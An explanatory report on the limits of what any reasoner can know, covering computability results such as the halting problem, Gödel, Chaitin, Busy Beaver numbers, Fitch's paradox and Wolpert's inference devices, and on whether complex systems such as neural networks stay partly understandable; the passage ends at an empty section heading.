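# Limits on what any intelligence can know, and whether complex systems always stay partly understandable

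## What does it mean to understand a system, and what is being claimed?

This report concerns two general claims. The limit claim is that for every intelligence, human or artificial, there is something it cannot know or do. The remainder claim is that humans can understand some part of every complex system, or some aspect of its behaviour, however opaque the system is. Since the first claim is about reasoners and the second is about systems, both could be true, or either one alone. How plausible they are depends a good deal on what "understand", "every" and "some" mean.

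### Predicting, describing and understanding

In the thirteenth century John of Wallingford, a Benedictine monk, collected a manuscript containing a table for the "flood at London Bridge". *Tidal science before and after Newton* (Woodworth, 2023) describes the table's fixed rule. At new and full moon the flood comes 3 hours 48 minutes after the Moon crosses the meridian, and on each following day it comes 48 minutes later. Using the rule requires only addition. Five days after new moon, for example, the flood comes four hours later in the day than it did at new moon.

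Nobody who used the table knew why the sea rises, though people knew many regularities in the tides. In the eighth century, the English monk Bede noted that the sea rises and falls 684 times in twelve lunar months, rather than the 708 times it would if it followed the Sun. But he explained this by saying that the Moon blows on the water. Nine centuries later, Galileo attributed the tides to the Earth's motion, but his theory gave one tide a day, and most coasts have two. In *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon uses the mariners of this period as a standard example of prediction without explanation, because they could forecast the tides from the position and phase of the Moon but did not know the causal connection. They couldn't use the table to work out what would happen if the Moon were twice as far away. A physicist with Newton's theory can, because the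 Moon's tide-raising force falls with the cube of its distance. It would drop to about an eighth, while the Sun's would stay the same.

Biologists can use evolutionary theory to explain how a species came to have its features, but they cannot predict in any detail what its descendants will look like in a million years. Michael Scriven used this in 1959 against Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who held that an explanation is the same argument as a prediction, except that it is given after the event rather than before. Salmon thinks the example proves a little less than Scriven wanted, because if evolutionary theory is statistical, the example counts only against a broader version of the thesis that also covers statistical explanations. Scriven also used the example of paresis, a late form of syphilis that develops only in people with untreated latent syphilis, and in only about a quarter of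 them. The untreated infection explains why a patient has paresis, but the better forecast for any one infected person is that paresis will not develop.

Prediction still matters to explanation. Douglas argues in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* that an explanation is a tool for generating new predictions. The tides example supports her view, because Newton's theory can also predict the tides for a Moon in a different orbit, while the tide table covers only London Bridge under present conditions.

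A complete description of a system can also fall short of understanding it. An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, which an automatic procedure tunes on examples. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects in pictures, and that after training it has millions of weights. They can read every weight, compute every step, and predict the output for any picture by running the network. Yet they report that neither they nor anyone they know feels that they grasp how such a network tells a cat from a dog. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, similarly write that researchers know these systems to arbitrary precision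 as mathematical objects, but that it is not obvious how to get from there to an understanding of what the systems do.

From here on, understanding a system means grasping an explanation of it well enough to say how the system would behave if something changed. This is close to a definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) draws from Stephen Grimm's work. On his view, a person who understands a system has something like a map of what depends on what, and can change one item on the map and anticipate which others will change as a result. A good car mechanic can do this with an engine she has never seen before. Strevens insists in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (2024) that a person must grasp an explanation, not merely have it. Somebody who hears from a reliable source that the Moon's pull causes the tides knows the cause, but may still be unable to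 say how the tides would differ if the Moon were farther away.

Some philosophers, including Kareem Khalifa and Emily Sullivan, doubt that understanding requires any mental ability that ordinary knowledge does not. That dispute is about psychology, and the what-if test applies whichever side is right. The test also distinguishes understanding from the feeling of understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift when they don't. Lillicrap and Kording do not feel that they grasp their networks, but that is only weak evidence that they don't. A list of what-if questions that they could answer only by running the network again would be better evidence.

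### Two readings of the limit claim

"Every intelligence misses something" is easy to confuse with "there is something every intelligence misses". Suppose there are only two people, Ada and Ben, and only two facts worth knowing.

| | Where the safe is | The combination of the safe |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | can know | cannot know |
| Ben | cannot know | can know |

Each row has a gap, so each person misses something. Neither column consists only of gaps, so there is no fact that both people miss. In symbols, with $K(i,f)$ for "intelligence $i$ can know fact $f$", the table makes $\forall i\,\exists f\,\neg K(i,f)$ true and $\exists f\,\forall i\,\neg K(i,f)$ false. The first formula is the separate-gaps reading of the limit claim, and the second is the common-gap reading. The common-gap reading implies the separate-gaps reading, because a fact that nobody can know is a gap for each person, but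 the table shows that the converse fails.

If reasoners have only separate gaps, one may understand what another cannot, so a person who reaches a limit has a reason to look for a different kind of mind or a better machine. That search would not help with a gap that all reasoners share.

Ada and Ben can open the safe together, even if neither ever learns what the other knows. If a team counts as an intelligence, then the pair is a third intelligence with no gaps, and the limit claim is false in their world. More generally, if the number of intelligences is finite and any group of them counts as one more, separate gaps do imply a common gap. There is something the team of everybody can't know, and no member can know it either, because the team can know whatever a member can. The argument fails when there are infinitely many possible intelligences. Suppose there is an endless row of computers,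 each able to store numbers one digit longer than the computer before it can. Every computer and every finite group of them has some number it can't store, but each number can be stored by some computer in the row.

The words "know or do" also need to be narrowed. No intelligence can draw a square circle, but that isn't a defect in any intelligence, and a limit claim that rested on it would be empty. Any mind with a finite memory will also miss something, even if only a few names in an old phone book, so the separate-gaps reading is trivially true for finite minds. The arguments worth having are about gaps that matter to somebody, or gaps that would remain however much memory one added.

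### Complex systems and the remainder claim

Philosophers and scientists who study complexity have not agreed on a definition of a complex system. Most of them mean a system of many components whose interactions produce behaviour that one cannot work out by studying the components one at a time. Small changes may have large effects and large changes may have none, and feedback is common, so that what the system does now alters what it does next. Brains, cities, power grids, ecosystems and the climate are the usual examples. In 1948 the mathematician Warren Weaver distinguished disorganised complexity, as in a gas, where the molecules move more or less at random and statistics can describe the whole, from organised complexity, where the components depend on one another in ways that do not average out. The choice between these matters for the remainder claim, because if "complex" means "organised",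 every complex system has some order by definition, and one only has to show that humans can understand that order.

Before anyone can test the remainder claim, four things in it need fixing.

The claim that complex systems always stay partly understandable can refer to parts or to aspects. A part is a component of the system, such as a circuit, a module or an organ. An aspect is a feature of the system's overall behaviour, such as an average, a bound or a recurring pattern. A physiologist can understand the heart as a pump while knowing little about the brain, and a physicist can understand the pressure of a gas without following a single molecule. Herbert Simon's thesis that complex systems tend to be hierarchies of subsystems supports the claim about parts. Stephen Wolfram's assertion that even processes nobody can shortcut keep some predictable features supports the claim about aspects,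 but it needs a further step, because people can predict a feature without understanding it. The London Bridge table predicted an aspect of the tides four centuries before anyone could explain it.

Understanding might belong to one person or to a community with its instruments and computers. Which it is depends partly on whether people can pass understanding to each other, and philosophers disagree about that. Myles Burnyeat held that telling people something can give them knowledge but not understanding. A teacher who explains diabetes, for example, cannot count on her students understanding it as she does. Grimm replies that a latecomer who explains his lateness by saying "traffic" seems to pass on his understanding at once, provided that the listener has the right concepts. If Burnyeat is right, a thousand specialists who each understand one component of a machine do not add up to anyone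 who understands the whole machine. That is compatible with the remainder claim, which requires only that some part be understood, so one specialist is enough. Computers are a harder case. A big simulation might answer every what-if question while nobody could say why the answers come out as they do. On the definition above, that is not yet understanding, because no one has grasped an explanation.

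The claim also needs to specify a time. We can check whether humans understand some part of a system now, but only a proof of impossibility would refute the claim that they could one day understand some part of it. Lillicrap and Kording leave several outcomes open for a network trained on a complex task: people may eventually understand it, it may be intelligible only to superhuman minds, or it may be impossible to understand, in which case they suggest looking for a proof. Their question is about the network as a whole. Even under the most pessimistic of these outcomes, the remainder claim would still hold if people could understand one small circuit inside the network.

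The last question is whether trivial facts count as understanding. Anyone who sees that a tumble-dryer won't start because it is unplugged understands the problem in a modest way, and can predict what would happen if somebody plugged it in. The same is true of any machine that runs on electricity, including the largest neural network. If such facts count, the remainder claim is true of all these machines, but too trivial to be useful. The claim becomes interesting only if the part or aspect understood must bear on what people want to know about the system. How strict to make this requirement is a matter of judgement, and an argument that succeeds with a lax requirement may fail with a strict one.

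Ayonrinde and Jaburi make most of these choices in their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms by which neural networks generalise, that is, cope with cases outside their training data. This conjecture is narrower than the remainder claim because it covers only neural networks, not all complex systems. It is also stronger, because it says humans can understand how these networks generalise and not just some fragment or regularity. They argue that their branch of interpretability research, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs, is hopeless unless the conjecture is true. That gives the researchers good reason to hope it is true, but it isn't evidence that it is.

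### Algorithms, universal computers and Kolmogorov complexity

Many arguments about both claims borrow their terms from the theory of computation. An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that a person or machine can follow step by step without using judgement. One example is the London Bridge rule, which is to count the days since the last new or full moon, multiply by 48 minutes, and add 3 hours 48 minutes.

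A universal computer is a machine that can carry out any computation any other computer can, given enough time and memory. An ordinary laptop is one, apart from its finite memory, but a pocket calculator that can only do arithmetic is not. This matters for the limit claim because if a universal computer cannot do something even with unlimited time and memory, no other computer can either. Extending that limit to every intelligence requires the further premise that no intelligence can do anything a computer could not, which some people dispute.

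Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Take two strings of forty digits:

```
0101010101010101010101010101010101010101
1101000111010010110001001110101100011011
```

A program for the upper string can be as short as "print 01 twenty times". The lower one looks like a record of coin tosses, and there is no obvious way to produce it except to write it out in full, as in "print 1101000111…". With forty digits the saving is small and depends on the programming language. With a million digits, the program for the repetitive string hardly grows, while the program for a random string will almost always be about a million digits long, whatever the language. A random string therefore has very high Kolmogorov complexity, but it is not a complex system, because its digits do not interact.

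Short descriptions and understanding are clearly connected. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but Lillicrap and Kording note that a player who follows three rules can never lose. They know of no comparably compact way to judge a position in Go, and they think compactness is necessary, so far at least, for meaningful understanding. Compactness does not seem to be sufficient, however. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that zipping a file makes it shorter without obviously making it easier to understand, and they count as explanations only compressions that help someone understand.

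AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind published in 2017, is a more extreme case. It learned Go purely by playing against itself. If the sequence of random numbers used in training is fixed, the training code is a program that outputs the trained network exactly. The Kolmogorov complexity of the network's millions of weights is then no greater than the length of that code, which is tiny by comparison. Yet a programmer can understand every line of the code and still be unable to explain why the network chooses one move over another.

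## What do logic and mathematics put beyond every reasoner?

A reasoner with unlimited time and memory would still have some gaps in its knowledge. The simplest proof is about a program that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts the next digit.

### A sequence that fools its predictor

Suppose a program forecasts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s by choosing whichever has come up more often so far, or 0 if there is a tie. Someone who works out each forecast and writes down the opposite digit can make every forecast wrong. The counts start tied, so the program forecasts 0 and the first digit is 1. Now 1 is ahead, so the program forecasts 1 and the next digit is 0. The counts are tied again, so the pattern repeats and the sequence is 101010… forever.

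Another program forecasts 1 first, then always the opposite of the last digit. It gets every digit of 101010… right but every digit of 000000… wrong, while the majority program gets all of 000000… right. Like Ada and Ben, each program misses something the other can get.

Ada and Ben could open the safe together, but combining the two programs helps less. A third program could run both, follow whichever has made fewer mistakes, and soon learn both sequences. But it is also a predictor, so the same recipe produces a sequence that it predicts wrongly at every step. Shane Legg's 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* applies the recipe to every computable predictor, meaning every program that always delivers a forecast. Guessing at random doesn't help, because we can always write down the digit the predictor is less likely to choose, which makes its forecasts no better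 than coin tosses.

Each of these sequences can be predicted by some predictor. A program generates the sequence, so another predictor can run that program one step ahead and never be wrong. The recipe therefore supports the claim that every predictor fails on some sequence, but not the claim that a single sequence defeats them all.

Legg also asked how much a simple predictor can learn, where learning a sequence means making no more mistakes after some point. For any predictor, a program can generate a sequence it never learns by running the predictor and reversing each forecast. That program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so for a predictor 1,000 bits long there is a sequence with Kolmogorov complexity barely above 1,000 that it cannot learn. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must therefore have a complexity of roughly $n$ or more. A simple predictor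 can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always forecasts 0 learns a sequence that begins with a million coin tosses and continues with zeros for ever.

How much this matters depends on how hard the sequences are to compute. Legg describes one short predictor that, with unlimited time, learns every sequence whose $n$th digit some program can compute in fewer than $2^n$ steps. Sequences that only a complex predictor can learn take even longer to compute, so nobody could compute them very far in practice. But if the predictor's time is limited, the recipe produces much easier sequences that the predictor can't learn, because reversing a forecast takes hardly more time than making it.

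### The halting problem

A predictor might try to predict every sequence by running all possible programs side by side and following the shortest one that matches the digits so far. It would need a way to tell which programs will keep producing digits, because some will stop and it can't wait forever to see whether they produce another.

The halting problem is the task of deciding, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops or runs for ever. Alan Turing's work of 1936 showed that no computer can do this. A modern version of the proof goes like this:

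1. Suppose somebody has written a program H that solves the problem. Given the text of any program and an input for it, H always finishes, and correctly prints "halts" or "runs for ever".
2. Use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program P, D uses H to find out what P would do with its own text as input.
3. If H prints "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H prints "runs for ever", D stops.
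4. Now give D its own text. If H prints "halts", D loops, so H is wrong. If H prints "runs for ever", D stops, so H is wrong again.
5. This contradicts the assumption that H is always right, so no such program exists.

Plenty of halting questions are still easy. Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does, and a program whose only instruction is to go back to the beginning never halts. For any single program, either a program that just prints "halts" or one that just prints "runs for ever" gives the right answer. So the halting problem is a common gap if one counts the task of answering every halting question, which no computer can do, but not if one counts single questions, since some computer answers each one correctly.

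One objection is that real computers have finite memory. A machine with $m$ bits of memory has only $2^m$ possible states, so if it runs for more than $2^m$ steps without outside input, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. In principle, a bigger machine can therefore determine whether the first one ever halts. The objection is correct, but even 300 bits allow about $10^{90}$ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so it makes little difference to what anyone can find out by waiting.

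### Rice, Gödel and Chaitin

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a generalisation of Turing's result. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on which output a program gives for each input, and that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given property of this kind.

For example, a checker that could always tell whether a program prints 7 could also solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program M halts, we could write a new program that runs M with its output hidden and then prints 7. The new program prints 7 exactly when M halts, so the checker's answer would show whether M halts.

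Rice's theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as how many lines it has, or about its first thousand steps, which can be checked by running them. It also allows a checker that answers correctly for many programs and prints "don't know" for the rest. And programmers can write a program together with a proof of what it does, which is the aim of formal verification.

The halting problem also limits what can be proved. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference that lets a computer check whether a proof is valid. If a system that includes basic arithmetic and proves only true statements could prove, for every program, either that it halts or that it doesn't, a computer could answer any halting question by generating the system's proofs one after another until the answer turned up. No computer can do that, so for any such system, at least one program runs for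 ever and the system can't prove that it does.

Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof of his first incompleteness theorem constructs, for a formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, a sentence G that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in F". If F proved G, G would be false. So if F proves only truths, it cannot prove G, and G is therefore true. J. Barkley Rosser later showed that such a system leaves some statement undecided as long as it is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel's second theorem states that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

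Mathematicians can still prove G in a stronger system, for instance by adding G to the axioms, although the stronger system has an unprovable sentence of its own. This limit does not apply to every part of mathematics. Alfred Tarski, for example, found a method that settles every question in elementary geometry.

A mathematical truth without a proof might still have a convincing explanation. For example, mathematicians have not proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, but most find the statistical reasons for believing it convincing. In *Explanation-Gödel and Plausibility-Gödel*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers whether every mathematical truth might have an explanation of this looser kind. Suppose that a computer can check these explanations and that only true statements have them. Then, by Gödel's reasoning, the sentence "this sentence has no convincing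 explanation that the checker accepts" is true and has no such explanation. Aaronson points out that explanations that meet both conditions are really proofs. So if every mathematical truth has a convincing explanation, either no computer can check all these explanations or some false statements have them too.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Gregory Chaitin proved that for each consistent formal system there is a number $L$ such that the system cannot prove of any particular string that its complexity is greater than $L$. So even if a string such as 1101000111010010… has no obvious short program, the system cannot prove that every program for it is longer than $L$.

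The argument uses a program that searches through the system's proofs until it finds one of a statement of the form "the complexity of string $s$ is greater than $L$", and then prints $s$. The program needs a fixed number of instructions plus enough digits to write down $L$. Since a number in the billions takes only about thirty binary digits, the program is shorter than $L$ bits once $L$ is large enough. The search can then never succeed, because if it did, a program shorter than $L$ bits would print a string that no program of $L$ bits or fewer can print.

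Yet all but finitely many strings do have a complexity greater than $L$. Among strings of a million binary digits, fewer than one in a thousand have a program more than ten digits shorter than the string itself, because there are too few short programs. Somebody who tosses a coin a million times can therefore be more than 99.9 per cent sure that the result is very complex, and still be unable to prove it. The theorem limits proofs about individual strings, but people can still prove things about strings in general and form well-founded beliefs about particular ones. Proving that a string is simple can also be easy, since it only takes a short program that prints the string.

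Legg applies Chaitin's method to predictors. There are programs that learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$, but for each consistent formal system, once $n$ is large enough, the system cannot prove this of any particular program. He estimates that this happens at around $n = 1000$. Since no one can then identify such a program by proving that it works, he concludes that developing very general prediction algorithms must at some point become mainly a matter of experiment.

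### Busy Beaver numbers

The Busy Beaver numbers make these limits concrete. They involve Turing machines, which are a very simple model of a computer. A Turing machine has an endless tape divided into cells, each containing 0 or 1, and a head that reads one cell at a time. A table determines what it does next. Here is the whole table for a machine with five states, A to E:

| State | If the cell contains 0 | If the cell contains 1 |
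|---|---|---|
| A | 1RB | 1LC |
| B | 1RC | 1RB |
| C | 1RD | 0LE |
| D | 1LA | 1LD |
| E | halt | 0LA |

The entry 1RB means "write 1, move one cell to the right and go to state B". The machine starts in state A on a tape full of zeros, and it halts after 47,176,870 steps.

BB($n$), the $n$th Busy Beaver number, is the largest number of steps that any $n$-state machine can take before halting. Tibor Radó introduced the idea in 1962 as a simple example of a function that no program can compute. If a program could compute BB($n$) for every $n$, it could determine whether any $n$-state machine halts by running the machine for BB($n$) steps. A machine still running after that would never halt. An overestimate of BB($n$) would work too, so the Busy Beaver numbers eventually outgrow every function that a program can compute.

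| States | BB | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Radó |
| 2 | 6 | Radó |
| 3 | 21 | Lin and Radó |
| 4 | 107 | Brady, 1983 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 | bbchallenge, 2024 |
| 6 | more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10 | exact value unknown |

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state machine above in 1989. The next year Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted that nobody would ever prove it was the champion. The proof took another 34 years, and *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how it came about. Tristan Stérin set up the website bbchallenge.org in 2022, and hundreds of people eventually contributed, most of them without an academic post. There are almost 17 trillion possible five-state tables, but many differ only in the names of the states or in entries that the machine never reaches, so only 181,385,789 machines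 had to be checked.

The contributors wrote programs called deciders, each of which can determine whether certain kinds of machines halt. No decider can work for every machine, since it would solve the halting problem. None of the deciders worked on thirteen of the machines, so people had to find a separate proof for each. One of these, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than $5.41 \times 10^{51}$ steps before it settles into an infinite loop. No one could classify another, Skelet #17, until Xu (2024) proved in *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* that it never halts. In spring 2024 a contributor known as mxdys released a proof of the whole result in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. People thus answered the halting question for all 181,385,789 machines, even though no general method exists.

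The six-state case is far harder. In the table above, 10↑↑3 means $10^{10^{10}}$, a tower of three tens. If $A$ is the value of a tower of slightly more than eight tens, and $B$ is the value of a tower of $A$ tens, then BB(6) is greater than a tower of $B$ tens. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, in June 2025 mxdys discovered the machine that gives this bound, and 1,303 six-state machines were still undecided on 30 October 2026, or 608 if equivalent machines count once.

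One of the undecided machines is called Antihydra. Start with 8 and keep multiplying by one and a half, rounding down, to get 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. Antihydra halts if there have ever been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up about as randomly as heads and tails, the chance of halting is less than one in $10^{224,000,000}$. But nobody has proved that it never halts, and the problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians have been unable to prove for decades. Blanchard and colleagues warn that probabilistic arguments like this one can fail. Under some bad models, a machine is certain to halt even though people have proved that it won't. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of BB(6), but they acknowledge that such predictions have a poor record.

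Machines with more states can test famous conjectures. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and there is a 25-state machine that halts if and only if the conjecture is false. Anyone who knew BB(25) could in principle settle the conjecture by running this machine for that many steps, although no physical computer could finish.

Standard set theory also cannot settle whether some Turing machines ever halt. Nearly all of mathematics can rest on the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, or ZF. Consider a Turing machine that goes through every proof in ZF and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts, but ZF cannot prove this. Such a proof would amount to ZF proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. ZF also cannot prove the BB value for that number of states. If it could, as Aaronson explains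 in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, it could also prove that the machine runs for longer than this value, and therefore for ever.

In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Aaronson published the first explicit machine of this general type, with 7,910 states. By August 2025 the smallest known had 432. The history in BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists four new records between 11 and 21 October 2026, the last a 215-state machine by Vladimir Reshetnikov. The discoverers of two of the four used ChatGPT, and people used Claude to help write computer-checkable proofs for the last three. Since the proof of BB(5) needs nothing beyond ZF, the first Busy Beaver number that ZF cannot determine is between BB(6) and BB(215).

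A reasoner who adds the axiom "ZF is consistent" to ZF can still easily prove that the 215-state machine never halts. Most mathematicians believe that axiom, though they cannot derive it from ZF.

### Are human minds exempt?

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that human minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. Suppose that a formal system F proves exactly the arithmetical statements that a human mathematician can prove. F cannot prove its Gödel sentence G, but the mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true. So she can prove something that F cannot, and F doesn't capture her reasoning. Since the same argument works for any F, no formal system captures her reasoning, and no computer could do everything she does.

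The standard reply, which goes back to Hilary Putnam, is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if F is consistent*, G is true. F can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. If F captures all her reasoning, this means knowing that her own reasoning is consistent, and nobody has shown how she could establish that. Feeling sure is not enough, since Gottlob Frege was confident of the axioms on which he tried to base arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them.

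F might also be so long and complicated that she could not recognise it as a description of her own thinking. Then she could never write down the relevant G, let alone see that it was true. Penrose's later version of the argument tries to avoid this problem by having the mathematician suppose that she is F and reason from there. But it still assumes that she knows her own reasoning is sound, and David Chalmers replied that this assumption alone leads to a contradiction, whether or not she is a machine.

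The reply doesn't prove that humans are machines. It leaves open that people can do things no computer can, in which case limits on computers would not automatically apply to them. But they would still face limits of this sort. Turing considered a computer with an "oracle" that answers every halting question about ordinary computers. Such a computer still can't solve the halting problem for computers with the same oracle, because the halting proof doesn't depend on how H gets its answers. It requires only a D that can consult H and do the opposite of what H predicts. David Wolpert's inference devices, which belong with the question of predicting one's own world, extend this reasoning beyond computers.

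### A truth that nobody can know

Another argument for the common-gap reading requires no assumptions about computers or formal systems. Frederic Fitch published it in 1963 and credited it to an anonymous referee, who turned out to be Alonzo Church. The argument starts from the premise that some truth is never known and concludes that some truth *cannot* be known by anyone.

Suppose that one morning there were a great many pebbles on a certain beach, that nobody counted them, and that the tide then carried them off. The number was odd or even, but nobody will ever know which. Say it was even. Then this sentence is true:

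*The number of pebbles was even, and nobody ever knows that it was even.*

The sentence is true, but nobody can know it. Anyone who knew it would know both halves, including that the number was even. But then the second half would be false, and nobody can know something false. If the number was odd, the same argument applies to the corresponding sentence with "odd".

Let $Kp$ mean "somebody at some time knows that $p$". The argument needs only two principles: whoever knows a conjunction knows both parts, and whatever anyone knows is true. If $K(p \wedge \neg Kp)$, then $Kp$ and $K\neg Kp$ by the first principle. By the second, $K\neg Kp$ implies $\neg Kp$, which contradicts $Kp$. So $p \wedge \neg Kp$ can be true, but nobody can know it.

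Ada can't know the sentence "the number was even and Ada never knows it", but Ben can. If we replace "Ada" with "nobody", Ben can't know the sentence either, and neither can any other reasoner, however powerful. The premise that some truths are never known is hard to deny unless there is an omniscient being.

The argument was a serious problem for philosophers such as Michael Dummett, who held that a statement can be true only if it is possible in principle to know it. If Church and Fitch are right, anyone who says that every truth can be known must also accept the absurd conclusion that every truth *is* known at some time. In 2001 Dummett replied that the principle should apply directly only to basic statements. "The number was even" is basic, but the sentence about the pebbles is compound, so it can be true because its parts are true, even if no one can know the whole.

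Dummett later gave a different reply based on intuitionistic logic, in which we may not assume that a statement is either true or false unless we have a way of finding out which. In that logic, the claim that every truth can be known does not imply that every truth is known. It implies only that if $p$ is true, then it is not the case that nobody ever knows it, and Dummett was willing to accept that. But this reply rejects the starting point of the pebble argument, that the number of pebbles was either odd or even. An intuitionist may decline to say so once the pebbles are gone, and therefore does not have to accept that there is a truth nobody knows. Most people find it much easier to believe that the number was one or the other.

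Neil Tennant restricts the principle in another way. He applies it only to statements that somebody could know without contradiction, which excludes the pebble sentence. Critics complain that this comes close to saying that every truth can be known except those that can't. Tennant answers that the restricted principle still has content, because it rules out truths that are unknowable for reasons other than logic, such as truths for which nobody could ever find evidence.

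Tennant's restriction and Dummett's first reply both leave the pebble sentence unknowable, so they don't undermine the limit claim. But they suggest that the gap is small. Somebody could have counted the pebbles before the tide came in and known that the number was even. Somebody can also know that nobody will ever know that it was even. No one can know both together, and it is hard to think of anyone who would need to.

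## Could any intelligence predict the whole of the world it lives in?

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew, at one instant, every force in nature and the position of everything in it, and could analyse all this data. He wrote that "nothing would be uncertain" for this intelligence, and that it would see the future as clearly as the past. He thought that astronomy gave a feeble idea of it, but that the human mind would always remain infinitely far from it.

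Laplace assumed that the laws of nature fix the future exactly. On the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics they don't, so the intelligence he imagined couldn't predict everything. Even if they did, it would have trouble predicting a world it had to live in and measure with instruments.

### Predicting oneself

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even in a world that obeyed Newton's laws, a calculating machine could not predict all of its own future. One of his arguments borrows from Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy*, whose hero takes a year to write up the first day of his life, so he falls further behind the longer he writes. A machine that tries to record its own state completely has the same problem, because making the record changes the state. The machine also can't predict what it will print at noon by going through every step it will take until then, because it would get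 the answer at noon at the earliest.

A machine can still predict a good deal about itself by taking shortcuts. One that always prints 7 can predict well before noon that it will print 7 at noon. So Popper's argument rules out complete self-prediction but allows many particular predictions.

Popper also pointed out that learning a prediction can change what happens. He called this the Oedipus effect, after the king whose father brought about a prophecy by trying to escape it. The neuroscientist Donald MacKay went further and concluded that a prediction about a person's future can't account for the effect of that person learning it (reported in Marshall, 2018, *New proof reveals fundamental limits of scientific knowledge*).

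MacKay's claim is too strong. Suppose the radio forecasts each morning how many people will visit a small beach, and a higher forecast makes more people stay away. If the number of visitors is 800 minus 0.6 times the forecast, then a forecast of 500 is exactly right, because 800 − 0.6 × 500 = 500. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and independently Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that such a forecast exists under fairly general conditions, chiefly that a small change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome.

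A yes-or-no question may have no such middle value. Suppose an engineer wires a lamp to a predictor, so that the lamp lights at noon if the predictor's answer at eleven is "no" and stays dark if it is "yes". If she asks at eleven whether the lamp will be on at noon, either answer will be wrong. This is the same construction that made every sequence predictor fail, with the lamp in place of the next digit.

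### Wolpert's inference devices

In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), David Wolpert generalized this kind of example into a theorem. Let $U$ be the set of all histories of the universe, across all of space and time, that the laws of physics allow. A scientist and her instruments and computers are part of the universe, so its history $u$ determines both how she sets up her equipment, including which question she asks, and what answer she reaches. Wolpert calls the setup $X(u)$ and the answer $Y(u)$, which is $+1$ for "yes" and $-1$ for "no". An inference device is the pair $(X, Y)$, provided that the answer is "yes" in some histories and "no" in others.

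A quantity $\Gamma$ is anything whose value depends on the history, such as whether the sky over Greenwich is cloudy at noon. A device infers $\Gamma$ if, for each possible value $\gamma$, the scientist can choose a setup that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is $\Gamma$ equal to $\gamma$?" In symbols, for every $\gamma$ there must be a setup $x$ such that in every history with $X(u) = x$,

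$$Y(u) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } \Gamma(u) = \gamma \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Wolpert proves that every device fails to infer some quantity. One example is the device's own answer, $Y$. To infer $Y$, the device would need a setup that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is your answer 'no'?" In every history with that setup, $Y$ would have to be $+1$ (yes) exactly when it is $-1$ (no), which is impossible.

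Even a question that doesn't mention the device can force it to answer wrongly. Under Newton's laws, different states of the universe at eleven lead to different states at noon. Suppose we take every state at eleven in which the device is answering "yes", work out what each will have become by noon, and ask the device whether the universe at noon will be outside the resulting set. It will be outside exactly when the device does not answer "yes" at eleven, so the device's answer is bound to be wrong. The argument works without a lamp because the device's answer leaves traces in the world anyway.

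Popper's argument depended partly on speed, but Wolpert's doesn't. His theorem holds even if the answer comes after the event, so it also covers observation and memory. It holds for devices more powerful than any computer, so it doesn't depend on the halting problem, and it holds in a finite world without chaos. It holds even if somebody has already loaded the correct answer into the device. Combining several devices doesn't help, just as combining the sequence predictors didn't.

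The theorem assumes that the device is part of the world, so it would not apply to an intelligence outside the universe whose answers had no effect on anything inside it. The theorem also concerns guaranteed answers, meaning answers that are right in every history compatible with the setup.

Wolpert's result supports only the separate-gaps reading of the limit claim. Every device fails to infer some quantity, but he also shows that for any single quantity, some device can infer it. This second result is weaker than it sounds, because his definition of inference is loose. A device gets credit for correctly answering "Is it cloudy?" if its setup can occur only in histories with a clear sky and it then always answers "no". The loose definition also makes the impossibility result stronger, since devices fail even by that standard.

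Such a device can't be right in whichever answer controls the lamp, but it can know everything else about the lamp. It could understand the wiring perfectly and know that the lamp will do the opposite of whatever the device answers. It could even print "the lamp will be on" on a second sheet of paper before giving "no" as its official answer. If the engineer rewires the lamp to respond to the second sheet, the device can no longer be right on that sheet.

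### Two predictors

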